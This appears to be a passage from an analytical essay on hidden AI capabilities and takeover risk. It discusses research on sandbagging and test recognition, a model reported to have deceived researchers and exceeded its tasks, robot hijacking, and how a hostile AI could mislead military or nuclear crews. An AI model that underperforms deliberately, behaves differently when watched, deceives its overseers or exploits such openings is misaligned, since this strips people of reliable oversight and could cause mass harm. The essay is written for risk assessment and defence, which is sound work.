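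More encouragingly, both sandbaggers in the game performed as well as they could after training on a single correct answer. So testers may not need to know whether a model is sandbagging if they train it briefly before measuring what it can do. But the first team had built the underperformance into its models directly, and Taylor and colleagues warn that training might not reveal an ability as easily if a model had its own reasons for hiding it. Their tests also had clear right answers, unlike planning a military campaign.

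### Models that recognise tests

An AI that wants to hide an ability only from testers has to know when someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked them which was which. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

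Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* uses a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. It reports signs that Anthropic's model Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive behaviour, where Claude never mentioned a suspicion, and under 1% in real use.

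A model's recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test saying that it was part of a benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it "very tentative".

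Anthropic checked a related model, Mythos 5.2, and found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports the opposite of what the treacherous turn predicts. All six models studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its understanding of the test's purpose did matter, since true and false descriptions of that purpose moved its score in opposite directions. This is good evidence that these models were not simply behaving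 well because they were being tested. It is weaker evidence about hidden abilities, because the tests measured how agents respond to warnings and restrictions.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. A model that misbehaves in every test and never in real use can have the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both. In another of the paper's examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If recognising tests lowers its rate by 20 percentage points, it schemes in 25% of real cases. A model that does something dangerous in a test has still shown that it can do it, but a failure may only mean that it didn't try.

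Testing has also found misbehaviour in a model that was about to go on sale. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so a very capable model can still misbehave where its makers will see it. This case doesn't show how many other models passed because they behaved better under observation. Catching such models may also be getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security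 Institute warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### The same machine with new software

A robot can have hidden capability without deceiving anyone. Figure's household robots became far better at chores through better-trained software alone, and nobody could have predicted the improvement by inspecting their motors.

Such an improvement can also reach machines that people already own. In 2018 the magazine Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour, and declined to recommend it. Tesla sent out a remote update within days, and the same car then stopped in 133 feet with the brakes it already had.

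Software cannot overcome the physical limits of a robot's body, and regulators can learn much of what that body could do by having a person operate it remotely. The robot might be capable of more than the operator can show, because future software could react faster, but regulators would still learn more this way than by testing the robot as sold.

Figure's software improvement relied on recordings from tens of thousands of people, and collecting them would be hard to keep secret. If an AI could write good control software without such a project, there might be no warning before the update arrived. No AI is known to have done this for a general-purpose robot.

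### Flaws and intruders in installed equipment

The clearest real case of hidden danger involves human hackers. Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies say works for the Chinese state, broke into the networks of American organisations that provide services such as energy, water and transport. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* reports that the hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

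The American government's cybersecurity agency said the group was preparing to disrupt or destroy infrastructure in a major crisis or war (CISA, 2024). The hackers had access to IT networks, which handle information, but they might still have had to reach the separate computers that control machinery to damage a pump or a power line. Still, the case shows that hostile access to important systems can go unnoticed for years, and an AI could presumably establish such access too, or find and take over someone else's.

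Equipment that has never been hacked may still contain undiscovered flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

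Some commentators thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished exploiting a known flaw from finding a new one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

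The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, so the rise may have come from people searching much harder. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

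Anthropic measured and announced the jump in the model's ability, but the flaws had been hidden, some for many years in heavily tested software. Devices can therefore become more dangerous without changing, because an AI has learned to exploit flaws they always had. The same skill helps defenders, who can fix the flaws the AI finds. But many cheap cameras and TV boxes no longer get updates, or never did, so their flaws will last as long as the devices do.

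### What is hard to hide

A robot army would be harder to hide than software or stolen passwords because it takes up physical space. A million humanoid robots would need more than 50 times as many precision gears as went into all the humanoids shipped in 2025. They would also need magnets, batteries, warehouses and a lot of electricity. Suppliers, tax officials and people studying satellite images would all have a chance to notice.

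Governments have found it hard to hide factories, even with armies to guard them. Iran was still building its uranium plant at Natanz, later the target of Stuxnet, when an opposition group revealed it in 2002. Such discoveries can come late, and a small workshop is easier to hide than a uranium plant. If companies build a million robots for ordinary customers, an attacker would have to hide only the plan to hijack them.

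Concealment therefore helps an attacker most at the beginning. Volt Typhoon's access would have been useful in the first days of a war, but using it would have alerted the defenders. Owners would have started disconnecting equipment and looking for the flaw, and the attacker would have lost access it had taken years to build. An attacker might need only those first days to cause mass harm. To keep control for years, an AI would need fuel, replacements and repairs. People could see where these came from and try to cut them off, though they might fail.

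### Whether any evidence could count against it

If an AI can hide its abilities, a poor test result might mean that it is weak or that it is pretending. Danaher raises this problem as an objection to Bostrom, whom he compares with religious believers who say that humans cannot judge whether suffering is pointless, because God may have reasons beyond their understanding. In both cases, he argues, people appeal to a hidden, superior mind to block an ordinary conclusion from experience. Taking the treacherous turn seriously would mean accepting that Google's self-driving car might already be a superintelligence waiting to act.

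Danaher sees two ways to respond and does not choose between them. One is to reject the idea as absurd and go on trusting careful tests. The other is to accept it and stop AI research at once, since no test could provide reassurance.

The charge is fair against an imagined AI that can defeat every possible test. No observation could count against the existence of such an AI, so suspicion of it should not outweigh all other evidence. The charge is less fair against the claim that a particular model is hiding a particular skill, because tests can count against that claim. Finding nothing is reassuring, though, only if the test was likely to expose the skill. In an invented example, testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a skill, and their test never gives a false positive. If the test would expose the skill 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%.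 If it would expose the skill only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

A score that jumps after training on one or two examples would suggest that a model had been underperforming on purpose, although Taylor and colleagues found that models that weren't doing so sometimes improve too. A score far below chance would be stronger evidence. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets about 25 right, and a model that got only 10 would almost certainly be identifying many correct answers and avoiding them. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, borrowed this idea from tests for patients who fake memory loss, but it did not work on small models told to underperform. In the follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), none of the 12 cases fell significantly below chance, so the lack of a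 below-chance score does not rule out deliberate underperformance.

*Propensities Please* (2026) proposes testing a model while changing what it believes about its overseers. A model that hides its abilities to avoid being modified has no reason to hide them if it doubts that anyone would act on the result. If its score rises when it has such doubts, it is probably willing to sandbag (deliberately underperform), even if it has not done so in any particular test.

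The suspicion that a model is hiding a capability would be weaker if its score stayed the same after serious training and regardless of what it believed about the consequences, or if it were too poor at deception to hide anything. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether models can work out their circumstances and get round oversight, and argues that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully. A model could fail on purpose, but it would need some of the skill the tests measure to do so convincingly. The argument is therefore most persuasive when weaker models also fail and scores improve gradually from one model to the next.

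The record so far suggests that models attempt deception before they are good at it. The model that aimed for 50% wrote down its plan, and researchers noticed when GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive them. The record would not include models that deceived successfully, so it cannot rule them out. But clumsy attempts are to be expected if the ability develops gradually, and they give developers some warning.

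Hidden ability can explain a lack of evidence about machines' skills, but not why nobody has found the factories, spare parts and power supplies they would need to run the world without people. Unexplained orders for robot parts, or a large industrial site whose owners could not say what it was for, would be a reason to take the suspicion more seriously.

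## What changes as AI is built into more machines and weapons

The second half of the sceptic's seventh premise is that people who see a danger coming will act in time, because safeguards will develop at least as fast as the machines. How fast safeguards must develop depends on what is spreading. Factories need years to build millions of robots, but a government can give an AI system authority over existing weapons by signing an order, which is roughly how Skynet got its missiles in the first two films.

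### Counting humanoid robots

Market researchers agree that shipments of humanoid robots are rising steeply but disagree about the numbers. About 16,000 robots went into use in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026). Makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), both published on 4 December.

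Other firms' counts differ by thousands. Fortune (2026) gives the figure from the research firm Omdia, and *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) gives those from Omdia's competitor IDC. The remaining two figures come from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

| Counted by | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | over 13,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
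| Counterpoint Research | about 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | about 18,500 | close to 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | – | over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid, since some models have two arms but roll on wheels.

Most of these robots do little useful work. IDC estimates that about 30% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into real-world jobs, up from 16% in 2025. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, research and data collection at over 60%, manufacturing at 13% and warehouses at 5%. But TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. The word "commercial" may explain the gap, because many Chinese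 robots are hired out as performers, which could count as either commercial use or entertainment.

According to Counterpoint, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoid robots in six months. Factories installed more than 600,000 other industrial robots in 2025 and now have five million, according to *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). Most of these robots are arms fixed in one place.

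The humanoids that do work are often slow. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) describes a prototype for clothing factories that took ten seconds to move a piece of cloth to a table. The head of the company that makes it says it is 20–30% as efficient as a person. At 25%, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in five hours, not counting the work of the people who look after it. Agility's Digit is further along. It moved about 25,000 bins at plants of the German parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy, but each deployment so far covers one task in one controlled area.

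Tesla could change these numbers considerably. *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*, published by humanoid.guide, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that the company's Optimus robots were not in use in its factories "in a material way". In October he said that a production line had started and would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That would be about a million a year from one company, some 20 times this year's world total, but Musk has often missed his production targets.

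### What doubling every year would mean

Counterpoint expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. If they doubled every year after that, they would be 50,000 × 2ⁿ after n years. They would pass ten million a year when 2ⁿ reached 200, which takes about 7.6 years. In 2034 makers would ship 12.8 million humanoids, and they would have shipped more than 25 million since the start of 2026. The answer depends heavily on the growth rate:

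| Growth per year | Years until shipments pass 10 million a year |
|---|---|
| Threefold, roughly the rate in 2026 | about 5 |
| Twofold | about 8 |
| 50% | about 13 |
| 25% | about 24 |

Published forecasts are close to the doubling curve or somewhat below it. IDC expects more than 750,000 shipments in 2030, compared with 800,000 on the curve. TechNode's figures of 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 imply growth of about 70% a year.

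In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave reasons to distrust such curves. He pointed to the slow spread of Starship's delivery robots and to Waymo. Waymo's driverless taxis now work, but he expects the company to need years more to build factories and get permission from regulators before most taxis are driverless. He also thinks simpler machines with human helpers will stay cheaper for most jobs. The research firm Gartner takes a similar view of busy warehouses and predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains through 2028.

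The present mix of buyers strengthens Lee's case. Laboratories and dance troupes will tolerate a robot that breaks down, but their number is limited. Millions of further sales would have to come from owners who expect the robot to save them money. Counterpoint forecast in January that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoids in 2027, but factories and warehouses took only 18% in the first half of 2026.

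On the other hand, Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if humanoids multiplied rapidly, and shipments have roughly tripled in a year. Poor durability would also limit the fleet less while growth lasted, because on the doubling curve almost nine-tenths of all humanoids shipped by the end of 2034 would be less than three years old.

Even on the doubling curve, humanoids would take most of a decade to become as common as a popular make of car. The slow spread of robots gives governments time to set rules, though they may not use that time.

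### RAND's warning about capable robots

In their RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues warn that capable robots might be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker with AGI could search for a flaw that many robots share, take them over, and give them goals instead of step-by-step orders.

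They consider the worst combination to be high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. A factory arm may be strong and precise, but people can get away from it by leaving the room, while a robot vacuum can follow them but has no way to harm them. A robot with legs and good hands could walk to a pumping station, open the gate and close a valve. If the AI controlling it ran in a distant data centre, defenders could stop the robot by cutting the connection, but onboard computing removes that defence. It also means the attacker doesn't have to transmit the huge amount of video and orders that controlling a million machines live would require.

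No robot on sale has the whole combination. Robot hands are still limited, and leading AI models run on many powerful chips at once. Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that Nvidia released in 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a mid-sized language model but not for the strongest ones. But smaller models keep improving, so a computer that can't run a dangerous model today may be able to run one in five years.

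Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving a robot only the abilities its job needs, an idea from computer security, and list specific limits that regulators might impose. They describe the trade-offs in general terms and give no cost figures, so the last column is partly inference.

| Limit | What it would make harder | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only as much computing power as the job needs | Running an AGI model on a hijacked robot | Fewer new skills after purchase |
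| Less speed, strength or range of motion | Injuring people | Slower work and less lifting |
| Wireless signals only from authorised controllers | Hijacking by radio | No help from AI in the cloud |
| Updates only by wire, at an authorised charging station | Hijacking a robot in the middle of a task | New chargers and slower urgent repairs |
| Human approval before AGI writes or installs control software | An AI reprogramming robots unnoticed | Slower improvement |

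The limits on computing and on wireless signals conflict, because a robot with a weak computer needs a network to handle complex tasks. A maker who accepted both limits could still sell a good vacuum cleaner, but would struggle to sell a general-purpose servant. This is a serious problem for companies whose whole plan is to sell one robot that can do everything.

Wired updates would add little inconvenience, since a humanoid that runs for four hours on a charge has to visit a charger several times a day anyway. But they would give little protection if an attacker had taken over the maker's own update service, as Russian intelligence did with SolarWinds, because every robot would still install the malicious update within a day or so. Releasing updates in stages, starting with a few hundred robots, would help more.

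A remote update can't add hands or memory chips, so inspectors could check a robot's hardware for the dangerous combination before it went on sale. Vermeer and colleagues argue for starting now, while designs are still cheap to change. They add that if robots take over infrastructure repair, there may be few trained people to do it when an attack has made the robots untrustworthy.

### The American import ban

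The United States acted on one part of the problem in July 2026, when its communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made robots and power inverters to its list of security risks. The resulting bans apply only to new versions of these products, as Chan (2026) notes in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*.

IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) reports that the rule covers foreign-made ground robots over about two kilograms that move, sense their surroundings and connect wirelessly. It includes robot vacuums but exempts road vehicles and fixed factory arms. Models that already had approval can stay on sale, and IDC expects their makers to keep them competitive with new software. The ban therefore restricts new hardware but still allows software updates, the channel that RAND worries about.

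Suspicion of foreign makers has some basis. According to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*, a four-legged robot from Unitree contained a backdoor that connected it to a cloud service in China, and researchers found such robots on the networks of MIT, Princeton and two other universities. But American robots can have security flaws too, and the FCC's rule does not limit what any robot can do.

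IDC estimates that if the ban lasts until 2030, American shipments of humanoids that year will be 58% below its earlier forecast. American makers depend on Chinese motors, batteries and rare-earth materials, and IDC does not expect them to reach mass production before the end of 2028. A government that also wanted to impose RAND's limits would meet considerable resistance from its own industry.

### What AI does in military command

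An army can connect AI to its existing weapons within months, without waiting for factories to build robots. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to find objects in drone video. The current version, built by Palantir, puts satellite images, video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which forces could strike them. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that, with Maven, about 20 people in an American army corps did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003.

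Maven had its largest test in the American-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That speed does not by itself rule out careful checking, since seven officers on duty around the clock could have spent ten minutes on each target. But the law of war sets no minimum time for checking a target, and officers could just as easily have spent ten seconds on each.

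One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. TNW reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

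Amodei's assurance and the press reports can both be true. An officer who approves a strike relies on a map and a file that software has put together, and if the file is out of date, the approval may be a mistake. The same thing happened with older technology in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and killed both airmen.

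A hostile AI inside such a system could cause mass harm without having permission to fire. It could label a school as a barracks, or leave out a warning, and officers might then order the strike themselves. Takeover would be harder, because commanders would eventually notice that their forces were hitting the wrong targets, and they could still give orders by radio or in person.

### Computers that could deceive nuclear crews

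Munroe feared the same kind of deception in nuclear command, where computers could send false orders to the people who turn the keys. Some of those people would ignore the orders, he wrote, but "some certainly wouldn't".

A nuclear launch order would be difficult to forge, because even an AI that controlled every screen would need the right codes. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear attack. The order goes out as a coded message, and missile crews compare its codes with ones they keep in a locked safe. Two officers in a launch centre then have to turn their keys together, and a second centre has to agree.

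Faking a warning of attack looks easier than faking a launch order, because the order would then come from the real president. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, which might leave the president ten minutes or less to decide. Computers have raised false alarms by accident. On 9 November 1979, a training programme put a simulated Soviet attack on the screens of the American warning centre. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction.

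People resolved both cases by doubting the computer. The American officers checked directly with radar stations and satellite operators, whose systems had detected nothing. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. An AI that wanted to start a war would presumably simulate hundreds. It would also have to fake data from infrared satellites and ground radars at the same time, which is harder because they are separate systems with separate crews. The danger grows if a government merges the data into one display or has one AI summarise it all, because officers would then have no independent source to check against.

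### Promises of human control

Governments have made several promises to keep humans in charge, but few are in writing. The most recent came from meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) covers the first meeting, in September. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) compares the two sides' accounts of the second, in Shenzhen in November. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards.

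| Date | Who | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint written paper |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | American announcement |
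| November 2026 | Trump | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Spoken, without details |
| November 2026 | China | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November 2026 | Bessent | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Spoken, and in no written statement released after the talks |

None of these is a treaty, and none provides for inspections. Bessent's version is the broadest, covering all military decisions, but it has the weakest form. Being "involved" could also mean only approving a list of targets that software has drawn up.

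The wording of the nuclear promises matters for Munroe's scenario. The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a president who acted on a false warning would still be making that decision. The 2022 paper is better on this point because it also covers the information behind the decision, but neither Russia nor China signed it.

For other weapons, Pentagon policy since 2012 has required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each target, so it permits autonomous weapons. Both armies in Ukraine are already giving their drones more autonomy because jamming cuts the link to their pilots. A government that expected to lose a battle because human approval was too slow would be tempted to drop that step.

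### If armies no longer needed people

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the last stage of automation "supremacy", when a sector would produce more without people. Chess has reached it, since a human partner can only slow a chess computer down. She expects AI research to reach it before physical industries do, perhaps within about five years. AI would then learn physical skills from far less data and spread through mines, power plants and chip factories. Once AI reached supremacy there too, she argues, people would be no use in any physical contest with a clear result, including war. Every country would then rely wholly on an automated military, and taking over the world would be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted to.

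She places this well after the first self-sufficient AI, and no army is close to it yet. Tens of thousands of people still operate Ukraine's drones. Given her assumptions, the conclusion is hard to avoid, because nobody outside the automated forces would be strong enough to resist them. But it is doubtful that every country would automate its forces this far. Even if an army performs better on average without people, it may be a bad choice for a government that can't be sure whose orders it will follow.

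Rulers have long worried that their own armies might turn on them. Saudi Arabia, for instance, keeps a National Guard separate from its regular army, partly so that neither can seize power alone. A state could divide its AI in the same way by buying from rival suppliers, keeping missile warning, drones and logistics on separate systems, and barring any one system from updating the others, so that a hostile AI could not take over all of them through a single point.

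How well this works depends on whether the systems would fail separately. Suppose an army uses five systems, and each has a 10% chance of turning hostile or being taken over by an attacker in a given crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. But if there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that all five share, such as one in the same chip, base model or update service, the chance of losing all five rises to about 2%, almost all of it from the shared flaw. These numbers are invented, but real systems often share parts. AGIBOT and Unitree alone made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count, and many of their competitors use the same Nvidia computers.

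In the same example, the chance that at least one of the five fails is 41%, compared with 10% for an army with a single system. Splitting up an automated army therefore makes takeover less likely but may make mass harm more likely, because one rogue drone force could kill a great many people before the other four stopped it.

Physical separation can also fail. Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges although their control computers were not connected to the internet, probably on a USB stick that somebody carried in. Keeping some forces that can fight without AI would be a more dependable safeguard. The US Naval Academy took a similar precaution in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars because officers feared cyberattacks on GPS. It had dropped the subject in the 1990s, when satellites made it seem pointless.
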